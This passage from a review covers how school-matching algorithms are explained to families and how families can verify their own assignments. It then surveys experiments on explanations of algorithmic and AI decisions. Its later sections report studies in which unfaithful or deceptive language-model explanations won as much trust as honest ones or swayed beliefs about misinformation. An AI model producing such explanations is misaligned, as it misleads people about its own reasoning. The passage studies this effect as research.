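Some experimenters have changed the procedure instead. In *Iterative Versus Standard Deferred Acceptance*, Bó and Hakimov (2019) had students apply to one school at a time and learn the outcome before applying again. More students followed the honest strategy than under the standard version, and more of the assignments were stable. The researchers credit the feedback between applications. Easier reasoning may not be the only cause. In *Deferred Acceptance with News Utility*, Dreyfuss, Glicksohn and colleagues (2022) also found more honest behaviour in a step-by-step version, and they explain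 it by how people feel about good and bad news relative to what they expected.

Telling participants their place in the priority order can backfire. In an experiment summarised in *Beyond Strategy-Proofness*, this information reduced justified envy among top-ranked participants who had underestimated their rank, but often led to more misreporting among lower-ranked participants who had overestimated theirs. Letting participants choose in sequence and see the remaining places reduced justified envy compared with only telling them their rank. It did not eliminate the envy, even though the honest strategy in that version counts as obvious.

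### Simply telling people

If explaining the steps doesn't convey the guarantee, an authority can state it outright. Guillen and Hakimov (2018) tried this in *The effectiveness of top-down advice in strategy-proof mechanisms* with first-year economics students who had to write an essay. They first asked the students which of three topics they would most like, and most named the same one. They then used top trading cycles to divide the students equally among the topics. Because they already knew each student's favourite, they could see who later ranked a different topic first.

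One group received a description of the mechanism, another was told that it was strategy-proof, and a third received both. Stating the guarantee made students more honest, but describing the mechanism made them less so. Perhaps the details helped students devise strategies, although the experiment can't show what they were thinking.

A more recent laboratory experiment supports the same conclusion for deferred acceptance. *Procedural Information as a “Game Changer” in School Choice* (Hermstrüwer, 2025) compared the effects of explaining the mechanism, the best strategy, or both. Under deferred acceptance, learning the best strategy led to more honest rankings and more stable matches, whether or not participants also received a description of the mechanism. Under the Boston mechanism, where the best list depends on what other people do, information did not change strategic play. Participants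 still perceived the Boston mechanism as fairer (*Games*, Volume 16, Issue 3, 2025), which suggests that advice can change how people rank schools without persuading them that deferred acceptance is the fairer mechanism.

Tasnim and colleagues write that Amsterdam officials became less open about the algorithm after 2019, partly because earlier studies had found that more information about matching methods tends to increase manipulation. Guillen and Hakimov's evidence suggests it would have been better to describe the algorithm and also guarantee that false rankings don't help. But Amsterdam couldn't give that guarantee, because by then its rule could reward false rankings.

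In *The net effect of advice on strategy-proof mechanisms*, Masuda, Mikami and colleagues (2022) told bidders in a strategy-proof auction that they could not gain by bidding dishonestly. Honest bidding rose from 20% to 47%, a large effect, but more than half the bidders still did not bid honestly.

Parents also hear advice from people other than officials. In *Lying through Their Teeth*, an experiment by Guillen and Hing with top trading cycles, more than 80% of participants ranked honestly when nobody advised them. Wrong advice from a third party cut this to as little as 35%. Correct advice also lowered the share, and a mixture of right and wrong advice, which parents are likely to hear from other parents, lowered it substantially. Guillen and Hing conclude that most participants were confused and had ranked honestly only by default. Any advice, even good advice, may suggest to such people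 that they need a strategy. The essay experiment may have had a different result because the people running the match stated the guarantee themselves.

Official advice works only if people believe it, and they have sometimes been right to doubt it. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024) describes how the residency match used to assure medical students that honest ranking was in their interest. This was false, because the match then ran deferred acceptance with the hospitals making the offers, which can reward applicants for misreporting. Google made a similar false claim about its advertising auctions. The menu argument gives applicants who follow it a reason to rank honestly that doesn't depend on an official's word, though they still have to trust that the description matches the algorithm the authority runs.

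### Shorter explanations and small effects

The menu description did worse in the laboratory than its logic might suggest. Gonczarowski and Heffetz found that many participants could learn the full version and calculate results with it, but that it was harder to learn than the traditional description and left them with about the same understanding of strategy-proofness. The full version contained the one-sentence argument, but participants first had to work through a hypothetical match in which the schools made the offers, and perhaps had little attention left for the argument.

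The stripped-down version did much better. It told participants that their own ranking couldn't change the set of prizes available to them, and that they would receive the prize in that set they had ranked highest. It didn't explain how to find the set. Participants who received this version understood strategy-proofness far better than those told almost nothing, and better than those given the textbook-style statement. For Ana's parents, it would be something like "the other families' lists and the priorities decide which schools your daughter can have, and she gets whichever of those you ranked highest".

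This is still partly an assurance, because it doesn't prove that the algorithm behaves as described. But unlike "rank honestly, it's safe", it gives parents a reason they can use to answer a neighbour who recommends moving a safer school up. Gonczarowski and colleagues suggest that an authority could publish the full menu description with a short summary of this kind beside it. Families who want the calculation could then read it without everyone else having to.

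Katuščák and Kittsteiner (2025) tested a description of this type in *Strategy-Proofness Made Simpler*. They used top trading cycles and the brute-force way of finding the menu, with a short summary. Their description stressed that other people's reports determine which positions an applicant can get, and that she gets her favourite among those. It led participants to report their preferences more honestly, which supports this type of description with evidence from a different mechanism and research team.

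The gain was larger among people who were better with numbers. This is awkward for an authority that adopted a strategy-proof mechanism to protect families who strategize badly, because the explanation may be most useful to the families who needed it least.

The main objection to this work is that better understanding may not do much to change how people rank schools. In the 2024 experiment, the descriptions had only small effects on honest ranking on average, even though one conveyed strategy-proofness much better than the rest. If an authority cares only about the lists it receives, rewriting its brochure may not be worth the effort.

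Gonczarowski and Heffetz found a closer link between understanding and behaviour when they looked at individual scores. People who scored above a certain threshold on understanding of strategy-proofness ranked honestly at very high rates. This suggests that an explanation changes behaviour only when it raises people's understanding above that threshold.

That reading needs caution because the researchers had not registered the threshold analysis in advance and did not assign people their level of understanding. Participants with high scores may have been more attentive or better at reasoning, and might have ranked honestly after any of the five explanations. The small average effects are consistent with this possibility, but equally consistent with the descriptions having moved too few people over the threshold to change the average much. Telling these apart would require an explanation good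 enough to bring most people above the threshold, and a test of whether honest ranking rose with it.

Field trials with real careers at stake have so far revealed more about the choice of mechanism than about how to explain it. *An Experimental Evaluation of Deferred Acceptance* (2026) describes a randomised trial in more than 100 of the US Army's internal job markets, which together place over 14,000 officers a year. Compared with the usual process, in which managers direct the matching, deferred acceptance led officers to report their preferences more truthfully and reduced justified envy. The Army has since built the algorithm into its wider assignment process, according to *An Experimental Evaluation of a Matching Market Mechanism*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. The trial compared two ways of filling jobs, so it can't show how much of the increase in truthful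 reporting came from officers understanding why it was safe to be truthful.

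## Letting families check their own assignment

The menu argument can persuade a family that a rule is good, but the family may still be unable to tell whether officials followed it. Officials don't always follow the rules. In Chicago, the school board's inspector general audited more than 18,200 elementary admissions for 2016–17, and nearly 6,900 failed, according to a report quoted in *A Theory of Auditability for Allocation Mechanisms* (Grigoryan and Möller, 2023). Some of the failures may have been paperwork errors, but many principals didn't know all the rules, others knowingly broke them, and one improperly admitted her four children, a niece and a nephew.

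Assignments can also be wrong because of honest mistakes. In 2020, a new computer system in Gothenburg miscalculated distances to schools and produced nearly 450 wrong assignments (Sirguiado and Xie, 2026, *Credibility in School Choice*). In Boston, a grading error affected more than 100 applicants to selective schools in 2019 and 2020, and the district's own checks missed it. According to Möller (2025), in *Transparent Matching Mechanisms*, a pupil's tutor found the error by noticing that the pupil's grades didn't match the official admission scores. Most families don't have both figures to compare.

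### Checking a place against the cutoffs

Suppose a city gives each child one lottery number between 0 and 1, where lower is better, and no child has priority at any school. After the match, the city publishes each school's cutoff: 0.20 at school A, 0.35 at B and 0.80 at C. Nora's number is 0.31. She ranked the schools A, B, C and got B.

Her number is too high for A but low enough for B, so B is the best school on her list that she could have gotten into. She can confirm this without seeing anybody else's list. If the city had sent her to C, she would know something had gone wrong. Where schools have priority groups, the city must also tell families which group was the last to get in.

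Under deferred acceptance, every pupil can work out her own result from one cutoff per school. Gonczarowski and Thomas explain that top trading cycles needs a cutoff for each pair of schools, because a pupil may get into one school by trading away her priority at another. With about 400 high schools, New York would need about 160,000 cutoffs, more than it has applicants. Under either mechanism, proving that the whole match is correct takes much more information than letting each pupil look up her own place.

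Nora's check also depends on everyone's priorities being genuine. Many priorities rest on facts that families report, such as an address or an income, and English authorities have withdrawn offers after finding false addresses. Bansal, Ertemel and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Verification of Priority Claims in School Choice*, show that checking only the children who end up with places can miss a false claim that changed the result. A child who ends up with no place may already have caused a rejection that sent other children elsewhere. They propose checking a claim whenever it could affect which children a school holds at that step. In simulations, this gave the same assignment as checking every claim, with about 76% fewer checks.

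### What cutoffs can hide

The simplest way to defeat Nora's check is to publish a false cutoff. Suppose the last pupil admitted to B had the number 0.35, and an official's nephew had 0.60 and belonged at C. The official swaps their places and announces that B's cutoff was 0.34, the next-worst number there. The pupil with 0.35 thinks she narrowly missed B, and everyone else's assignment still fits the published cutoffs. Only the nephew's family can see that 0.60 should not have been good enough for B, and they have no reason to complain.

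If schools rank pupils in different orders, a wrong assignment can also pass the check when the cutoffs are true. Suppose schools A and B draw separate lottery numbers, as Amsterdam's schools did in 2015, and have one seat each.

| Pupil | Ranking | Number at A | Number at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | A, B | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Eli | B, A | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Under deferred acceptance, Dina applies to A and Eli applies to B. Nobody competes with them, so both get their first choice. Suppose the city instead puts Eli at A and Dina at B, and truthfully publishes cutoffs of 0.20 for A and 0.35 for B. Dina sees that her 0.50 missed the cutoff at A and her 0.35 met the one at B. Eli sees that his 0.60 missed the cutoff at B and his 0.20 met the one at A. Both conclude that the city assigned them correctly, although each has the school the other wanted.

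This can happen without corruption. Deferred acceptance produces this assignment when the schools make the offers, because A prefers Eli and B prefers Dina. The American residency match once ran this version, and published cutoffs would not have revealed it. If every school used the same lottery and had no priorities, as in Nora's city, only one assignment could pass everyone's check, so true cutoffs would be enough to verify it.

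### Verifying a result, and catching a switched rule

Hakimov and Raghavan (2026), in *Improving Transparency and Verifiability in School Admissions*, treat these as separate problems. Pupils face a verifiability problem when they can't tell whether the authority computed their match correctly, and a transparency problem when they can't tell whether it used the promised procedure. In a seminar summary, Hakimov says that under a transparent system, a corrupt designer can't switch the mechanism or give pupils false information without their noticing. Nora's cutoffs solve the verifiability problem, but the nephew's family and the city that misplaced Dina exploit the lack of transparency.

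Besides publishing cutoffs, the other solution to the verifiability problem is to ask pupils for one school at a time. A pupil names a school, learns whether it will hold a place for her, and names another only if it rejects her. Because she sees each decision as it is made, she doesn't have to work out what happened from a final list of cutoffs.

Hakimov and Raghavan prove that the two methods together can solve the transparency problem, which neither solves in general on its own. Dina's case suggests why. If she applies to A first and nobody else has applied there, the city can reject her only by announcing a cutoff better than 0.50. It would have to invent a rival applicant and keep that lie consistent with every cutoff and answer that pupils receive in later rounds. The approach can work for deferred acceptance, the Boston mechanism and top trading cycles.

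They also tested several versions of deferred acceptance in a laboratory experiment, comparing how well participants could use the feedback from each to verify their matches. The results strongly supported the proposed solutions. The experiment measured whether people could check a result, so it doesn't establish that parents who can check will trust their school district more. Asking families for one school at a time would also be slow in a large city, because they would have to respond over many rounds. But Bó and Hakimov found that it also made more students follow the honest strategy.

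### Innocent explanations

Möller asks which mechanisms would prevent an authority from deviating unnoticed, even without extra feedback. In his model, the authority announces a strategy-proof mechanism, keeps the lists secret and publishes the assignment. Each pupil knows the priorities and her own list. She has an innocent explanation for the assignment if the announced mechanism would have produced it for some set of lists from the other pupils. Dina's innocent explanation is that Eli must have ranked A first. A deviation is safe for the authority if every pupil has such an explanation, and a mechanism is transparent if it has no safe deviations.

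Deferred acceptance meets this standard only when it amounts to letting pupils choose schools one at a time in a single fixed order. But the deviations it allows are limited, since Möller proves that a deviation is safe exactly when it always gives a stable assignment. Each pupil can check her part of this condition by asking whether a school she prefers to her own admitted somebody with a weaker claim. If no pupil finds a violation, the whole assignment is stable.

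The result still holds if each pupil sees only her own place, her own priorities and a published cutoff for each school, even if the authority might lie about the cutoffs. In the nephew's case, any cutoff for B must either be one that the pupil with 0.35 meets, so she would know she had been cheated, or one that the nephew misses, so his family would know he had been favoured. Formally, the deviation counts as detected either way, but in practice an official would choose the cutoff that only the nephew's family could dispute. Möller acknowledges that pupils bribed to cover up a deviation fall outside the model. This is a serious gap, because the person favoured usually has a reason to keep quiet.

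Families can't check the main advantage of top trading cycles in the same way, because one pupil can't see that a beneficial trade is missing. If the city ran top trading cycles and wrongly left Dina at B and Eli at A, each would suppose that the other had not wanted to trade.

### How many families must compare notes

Parents can also pool what they know, as parents in New York did to reconstruct their schools' cutoffs. In *Auditability in School Choice*, Grigoryan and Möller (2024) measure how many applicants would have to pool their information to prove that an assignment is wrong. For each possible wrong assignment, they find the smallest group whose lists, priorities and results together prove the error. The auditability index is the size of the largest of these groups.

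The index is two for the Boston mechanism. If the authority gives a seat to the wrong child, another pupil should have had it because they ranked the school higher, or ranked it equally and had higher priority. Those two pupils can detect the error just by comparing their lists. For deferred acceptance and top trading cycles, the index is the total number of applicants.

For example, suppose Dina and Eli meet and discover that each has the other's favourite school. This could happen without a mistake if a third pupil, Fay, whose number at A is 0.40, applied to A. She would displace Dina, who would go to B and displace Eli, who would go to A and displace Fay. Fay would end up at C, and Dina and Eli would be exactly where they are now. They can't prove the city wrong without knowing whether Fay applied to A. If every other child in the city also had a number between 0.20 and 0.50 at A, Dina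 and Eli would need to see everyone's list. The proof by Grigoryan and Möller uses a case like this. In Amsterdam, hundreds of pupils could have gained from trades in 2015 while the rule was working normally, so finding a pair who want to swap doesn't prove that the city made a mistake.

Deferred acceptance is less vulnerable than this worst case suggests. Two pupils can together expose any assignment that gives one of them a seat the other wanted and had higher priority for. Only deviations that respect everyone's priorities, like the one that hurt Dina and Eli, can require a large group to expose.

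The index shows that a rule can be easy to play but hard to audit. Grigoryan and Möller find the same pattern in auctions. Auctions where the winner pays their own bid are among the easiest to audit, while the strategy-proof version, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, is among the hardest.

Some Chinese cities have knowingly chosen the rule that is easier to check. Their most sought-after high schools typically reserve at least half their seats for pupils from particular middle schools, in order to help pupils from weaker middle schools. Hu and Zhang (2025), in *Verifiable affirmative action in Chinese high school admissions*, found that 23 of 35 major cities assigned reserved and open seats in two separate stages. Pupils can easily check their scores against the cutoffs for each stage. But they may have to choose between a safe place in the first stage and a chance at a better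 one in the second, so ranking schools in their true order of preference isn't always best.

Assigning all the seats at once can avoid that dilemma, but it has produced results that pupils found suspicious. Of three pupils admitted to one school, the highest and lowest scorers might get open seats and the middle one a reserved seat. Shenzhen used a system that could produce such results until 2022, when it switched to two stages. Hu and Zhang design a version of deferred acceptance that avoids this trade-off. It fills open seats before reserved ones, makes it safe for pupils to rank schools honestly, and lets them check both their school and their type of seat against published cutoffs.

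### Why the best mechanism depends on what families see

Sirguiado and Xie use a narrower test that is closer to what parents fear. They call a mechanism credible if an official can't depart from it to the benefit of at least one pupil and still leave every pupil with an innocent explanation. The misplacement of Dina and Eli doesn't count because it helps nobody. One mechanism is more credible than another if, whenever the first allows such a departure, the second does too.

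| What families see | More credible mechanism |
|---|---|
| Every pupil's assignment | Deferred acceptance |
| Only their own child's assignment | Top trading cycles |

The ranking assumes that families know the schools' full priority orders. The earlier example with changed priorities shows why the ranking reverses when they don't. Deferred acceptance put Cal at X, Ben at Y and Ana at Z. Ben and Cal each preferred the other's school, but Ana had higher priority at X than Ben did.

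Suppose an official quietly swaps Ben and Cal. If families can see the whole assignment, Ana sees that Ben got a place at X, which she wanted and where she had higher priority than he did. Deferred acceptance could never produce that result, so she knows somebody broke the rule. Under top trading cycles, she couldn't tell whether anyone had broken it, because Ben might have got his place through a trade. Officials can therefore pass off some favours as trades.

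If families see only their own child's result, Ana can't detect a swap between Ben and Cal, because she gets Z either way. Deferred acceptance leaves some improvements like this one unmade, and an official can make them undetected. Top trading cycles would already have made this swap. The only other result Ben and Cal could explain is the one before the swap, which is worse for both of them and helps nobody.

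Sirguiado and Xie point out that most real systems come closer to showing families only their own result, so top trading cycles may be preferable where credibility is a concern. This conclusion needs caution because their ranking is based on when an undetected favour is possible, not on how much harm it does, and the swap in the example helps two children without hurting Ana. Authorities can also publish cutoffs, which reveal less than the whole assignment. Möller's result implies that, under deferred acceptance, cutoffs expose every deviation except those that respect all priorities, none of which would give any pupil a better school. The silence of the nephew's family is still a problem, but the district doesn't have to publish where every child went.

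Lotteries weaken the case for deferred acceptance. If Ana and Ben have equal priority at X and she doesn't know his lottery number, seeing him assigned there doesn't show her whether the seat should have been hers. Publishing the whole assignment doesn't make deferred acceptance credible, or more credible than top trading cycles, unless the authority also discloses enough about the lottery. Caps on the length of lists don't change the findings as long as families can list at least two schools.

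Deferred acceptance is more credible than the Boston mechanism no matter how much information families see. This seems to contradict the auditability index, but the index assumes that people share information with each other. Under the Boston mechanism, two pupils who compare their lists can expose any error, but a pupil on her own can explain almost any disappointing assignment by supposing that others ranked the school she wanted higher than she did.

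### Telling applicants their priority early

Families can also use information about priorities before the match to decide which schools are worth researching. *Priority Transparency, Admission Chances, and Information Acquisition in School Choice* (Artemov and Pan, 2026) tested this in a laboratory. Three participants competed for one seat at a school that paid 30 Australian dollars. A second school had room for everyone and paid each participant either 40 or 10 dollars, with equal probability. Before choosing, participants could pay to learn which amount they would get at the second school.

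For a participant who is sure of getting the first school, this information is worth 5 dollars on average, because it lets her get 40 dollars half the time and 30 the other half, instead of always taking 30. The participant with the lowest priority has less reason to pay for it, because she can get the first school's single seat only if both of the others turn it down. Learning also helps other people, since each participant who discovers that the second school suits her better leaves the seat at the first for somebody else.

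In theory, it can therefore be best to tell participants only roughly where they stand, so that those with poor priority don't give up on learning. In the experiment, however, the most complete disclosure produced the best results overall, followed by partial disclosure and then no disclosure. Participants who knew less made more mistakes and found it harder to work out how other people's decisions affected their own chances.

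Participants who were told their admission chances directly still did not always make good decisions. Some paid for information that wasn't worth the cost, or didn't pay for information that was, partly because they responded poorly to the chances they were shown. Artemov and Pan relate this to New York's "high", "medium" and "low" ratings, which some families worried were confusing and might undermine trust in the predictions. A three-player game is only indirect evidence about those ratings, but it suggests that authorities should test whether families can use a forecast as well as whether it is accurate.

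### What disclosure costs

A cutoff reveals one pupil's number at each school. A random lottery number contains no information about the child. An exam mark is more sensitive, and if a school admitted only one child from a small priority group, neighbours might work out whose mark it was. Publishing the whole assignment along with everyone's priorities would reveal much more, and could show which children have a disability or come from a poor family. Chinese authorities usually publish the identities of pupils in reserved seats. This helps people check for corruption, but classmates also learn who got in through a reserved seat.

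Grigoryan and Möller note that their index also measures how much privacy is lost in exposing a deviation, because it counts how many people must share private information. Cryptography might allow an authority to prove that it followed the rule without revealing anyone's data, but researchers have studied this mainly for auctions. Chicago and New Orleans have both used a more familiar solution, an outside auditor. The auditor can see every list and number, and so could catch the official's nephew when his family kept quiet. Other families would have to trust the auditor but wouldn't have to give up their children's privacy.

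Cutoffs can also mislead families who use them to predict next year's results. This year's cutoffs are right for checking this year's assignment, but next year's will depend on who applies and where. If B's cutoff was 0.35, a child with 0.33 the following year may look safe there. But if B becomes more popular and its cutoff falls to 0.30, she will miss out, and if her parents listed nothing below B, she may get no school. In India, commercial "college predictors" combine past cutoffs with current seat numbers to estimate applicants' chances, so families can still use forecasts when officials don't publish them.

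Under deferred acceptance with unlimited lists, an outdated cutoff, like New York's faulty odds, does harm only if it changes which schools a family lists or how it orders them. *Opaque Admissions*, a registered experiment, is designed to test how past cutoffs affect how people rank their options. In the meantime, authorities could publish several years of cutoffs together so families can see how much they change from year to year.

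## Experiments on explaining other algorithmic decisions

The school-matching experiments tested whether people understood a guarantee and ranked schools honestly. Researchers studying algorithms that grade essays, screen applicants or diagnose illness have instead mostly measured whether an explanation makes people trust the system or follow its advice.

### A lower grade than expected

Kizilcec's *How Much Information?* (2016) offers the closest parallel to a family that has lost out in a school match. A university class inspired the study. Some students complained that their teaching assistant graded more harshly than others, and the instructor calmed them by promising to adjust the grades statistically. The students became upset again when the instructor announced both the original and the adjusted grades.

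Kizilcec recreated this in an online course where learners graded one another's essays and an algorithm corrected for harsh or unreliable graders. The learners' course certificates depended on these grades. They had also graded their own essays, which showed who had expected a better result. Each of the 103 learners was randomly assigned one of three messages. The shortest gave only the grade. The second added that a statistical procedure had adjusted it for graders' bias and accuracy. The third also showed every grade the learner's peers had given and how the algorithm had changed it. Kizilcec then averaged each learner's answers to four questions into a trust score from 0 to 6.

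| What learners saw | Trust, if the grade was lower than expected | Trust, if it was about as expected |
|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and procedure | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Grade, procedure and individual grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Disappointed learners who saw only their grade trusted the system much less than satisfied ones. Explaining the procedure removed this difference, but adding the individual grades brought it back. The extra detail may have confused people, since learners who saw it rated their understanding lower than those who saw only the procedure. It may also have turned their attention from a fair procedure back to a bad result.

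Kizilcec concludes that designers should aim for "not too little and not too much" transparency. Three groups of 30 to 39 people, only some of whom were disappointed, provide limited evidence for that advice. About two-fifths of the narrowing between the first two rows comes from lower trust among satisfied learners, which could easily be chance. The score also combines things that should be measured separately. One of its four questions asked how well learners understood the grading, while the others asked about fairness, accuracy and trust in their peers.

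The experiment also did not test whether disappointed learners were wrong to lose trust. Someone who can see each peer's grade can more easily notice an unfair one, as New York parents did when they caught the waitlist error by comparing their numbers.

### What the public says about imagined decisions

Larger studies have asked people about decisions that didn't affect them. *Explaining Algorithms* (Boulu-Reshef and Louafi, 2026) surveyed nationally representative samples of adults in France, Germany and Italy, partly because European law now requires some explanations of algorithmic decisions. Each respondent evaluated six systems, from finance, health, public services, employment, online shopping and digital media. The experiment tested the effect of adding a plain, non-technical explanation to a neutral description of the system.

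The explanation made people modestly more willing to let the systems decide. Most of the increase came from warmer attitudes towards the systems, and a smaller part came from changes in what people believed about them. People still worried about privacy. An explanation that makes people like a system more without changing their beliefs about it much may reassure them more than it informs them.

*Factors influencing trust in algorithmic decision-making* (Marmolejo-Ramos, Marrone and colleagues, 2025) found no overall effect of explanation among 1,921 people in 20 countries. Participants rated how likely they were to trust and recommend algorithms in 12 invented situations. Half were low-stakes, such as choosing a restaurant, and half were high-stakes, such as hiring or deciding who gets medical care first. The explanation was a single sentence of jargon. In a hiring example, participants read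 that the algorithm "uses clustering statistical techniques and has shown high predictability when selecting candidates". This is evidence that jargon doesn't increase trust, but it doesn't show that clearer explanations can't.

The researchers also measured statistical literacy with 14 test questions. People who knew more statistics trusted algorithms less in high-stakes situations and more in low-stakes ones. For high-stakes situations, their model predicts that someone who answered every question correctly would score about 0.6 points lower on the five-point trust scale than someone who got them all wrong. Marmolejo-Ramos and colleagues suggest that people who understand statistics know that a model with good average accuracy can still fail badly in an individual case. The result is a correlation, and the researchers recruited their sample, whose average age was 26, through social media.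 But if better-informed people are warier of hiring algorithms, an explanation that lowers trust may have succeeded in informing people.

People also seem to want more than an explanation. *What Do People Want From Algorithms?* reports a survey experiment about proposed government systems, which were also hypothetical. Participants found an algorithm more acceptable when the person affected would get an explanation, notice of the decision and a hearing, with a human involved.

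*Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), a meta-analysis, reports a weak correlation of 0.194 between explainability and trust, so differences in explainability account for about 4% of the variation in trust. A stronger correlation would not necessarily be better, because some of the systems may not deserve the trust.

### More trust and warranted trust

Trust is warranted when people rely on a system where it is right and reject its output where it is wrong. An explanation can increase trust without making it more warranted.

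*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports an online study in which people could replace their own answer with one that an AI suggested. Among people with no experience of AI who read written explanations, most switched, and they did so almost as often when the AI was wrong (73.3%) as when it was right (76.7%). Those with AI experience switched less often but were better at telling good advice from bad, switching 51.1% of the time when the AI was right and 36.9% when it was wrong. If the study had used only a questionnaire about trust, the explanations would probably have seemed more successful with the people who had no AI experience.

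Many studies still rely on such questionnaires. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), a language model explained charts that were meant to explain an AI's decisions. People then felt that they understood more in all seven scenarios, and their trust rose significantly in six. The study measured how much people thought they understood and how much they said they trusted the system, so the results can't show whether the extra trust was deserved. The survey of New Haven families showed that feeling informed is a poor guide to being informed.

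### Catching the system's mistakes

A better test is whether people make more accurate decisions with an explanation than without one. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 27 articles on tasks such as sorting cases into categories. AI advice with an explanation improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no help, but by only 0.09 compared with the same kind of advice without an explanation. A gain of 0.09 would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

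Even that is probably an overestimate, because the gain was 0.28 in the studies with the highest risk of bias but 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero, in those with the lowest. Haag found no sign that any one type of explanation worked better than the others.

A small average can hide large effects in opposite directions. In a study that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026, 623 people without medical training looked at photographs of skin and judged whether each showed a harmless mole or a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the earlier version of the paper, describes the design. Each person judged 12 photographs, with and without a diagnosis from an AI that was right about ten and wrong about two. The researchers varied what accompanied the diagnosis. The table gives the change in people's accuracy,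 in percentage points.

| Shown with the AI's diagnosis | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Its confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Highlighted areas of the photograph | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation from a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Explanations that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong. Written explanations had the largest average gain, 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the confidence score alone, but only because the AI was right ten times out of twelve. If the effects in the table stayed the same, adding a written explanation would do more harm than good with an AI that was right less than about 58% of the time.

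The written explanations rarely included invented symptoms. They usually applied real criteria for melanoma to features that were ambiguous or only partly present, such as a slightly uneven shape, and people without training couldn't tell that the argument was weak. In a separate experiment, 153 primary care doctors had the harder task of naming the condition themselves, and the language model's explanations didn't mislead them in the same way. In MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, lead author Orson Xu says that those who could benefit most from AI are often "the ones most likely to be led astray by it".

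The two groups did different tasks, so their results aren't directly comparable. But it makes sense that people need some independent knowledge to use an explanation to check a decision, as the tutor who caught Boston's grading error had.

Other recent experiments also found that explanations did little to help people catch errors. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict either whether someone earned above a certain amount or whether a pupil would pass a course. All of them saw an AI's prediction, and three-quarters also saw an explanation, which was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive. None of the explanations detectably changed accuracy. People followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with none, and much of the increase in reliance across the explanation groups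 came from cases where the AI was wrong. That last finding is exploratory because the researchers had not planned the breakdown.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% of the time with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explanations improved people's overall use of the advice by two to four percentage points, but not by helping them reject wrong advice.

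A field experiment with real applications suggests the same. In *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), 72 experts and 156 community screeners evaluated 48 entries to a global health competition. Some screeners worked alone, some received recommendations from the language model GPT-4, and some received recommendations with reasons. According to iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, which reports a later version of the findings, recommendations alone improved decisions. Adding reasons made screeners more likely to follow the recommendations and less likely to challenge the AI when it was wrong, but didn't improve their decisions.

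### Empty and misleading explanations

If people respond mainly to the presence of an explanation, a worthless one might produce almost as much trust as a real one. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues tested this in 2019 with an app that recommended food. Participants saw a real explanation, a justification that contained no information, or no explanation at all. The empty justification seemed to produce about as much trust as the real explanation, but the study had only 30 people in three groups and could easily have missed a difference.

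Later studies of language models make the finding more worrying. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites an experiment by Sharma and colleagues in which some explanations did not reflect how the model had reached its answer. People who saw one explanation at a time rated answers with these unfaithful explanations as just as trustworthy as answers with genuine ones. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Danry and colleagues in which deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did.

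This result is not so surprising, because someone writing a deceptive explanation can choose whatever sounds most convincing, while an honest explanation has to include the weak points. An organisation therefore can't show that its explanations are truthful by showing that people find them convincing.

### Explanations that gave people something to check

Palod and colleagues also tried to find explanations that would help people reject wrong answers. They recruited 125 people who had finished high school and showed each of them eight questions from a difficult Indian entrance exam in mathematics, physics and chemistry. An AI had answered half the questions wrongly. Participants earned 25 cents each time they judged an answer correctly. The last column of the table follows from the accuracy figures in the paper.

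| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| The model's full written reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but their figures are less clear-cut. People who saw the full reasoning judged just as many answers correctly (60.4%), and the group with no explanation did worst, at 53.8%, barely above chance. Each group had only 25 people, so differences of a few percentage points mean little. Still, only the two-sided version noticeably reduced acceptance of wrong answers, plausibly because a one-sided argument doesn't help readers see where the answer might be weak.

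Facts about a system's reliability may be more useful than arguments for its conclusions. *Testing the effectiveness of using psychology-intuitive information to promote responsible AI* (Antonicelli, Balagué and Safra, 2026) reports five studies with more than 1,000 participants. Telling people how much data an algorithm had learned from and how good that data was brought their view of the algorithm closer to its actual reliability. This is the clearest evidence here that trust became more warranted. The information helps because it would be different for a worse system. School cutoffs help families for a similar reason. By contrast, a fluent argument that a mole is cancerous may read much the same whether or not the mole is cancerous.

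Explanations can also expose a bad reason behind a prediction. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) asked people to act as loan officers, using an AI's predictions of who would default. When an explanation revealed that the AI had marked down borrowers for being female or non-White, participants were more likely to override its recommendation, even though following it would have been more profitable.

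Participants chose which of two unemployed people would receive a real interest-free loan of $10,000. According to Harvard D3's account of the study, about 80% chose to see the risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see the explanations. Chan found that people avoided explanations when their own bonuses depended on repayment, and did so less when the explanations looked purely financial. An explanation that could reveal discrimination is of little use if it is shown only to a lender who would rather not see it.

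### People judging and people being judged

In these experiments, only Kizilcec's learners explicitly received an algorithm's decision about themselves, so the other experiments provide limited evidence about families or rejected applicants.

In Kizilcec's study, explanation seemed to raise trust only among disappointed learners. Nobody in the surveys had received bad news, so the surveys may have missed the people for whom an explanation matters most. This could be one reason why Boulu-Reshef and Louafi found a modest effect and Marmolejo-Ramos and colleagues found none overall. The quality of the explanations is another possible reason.

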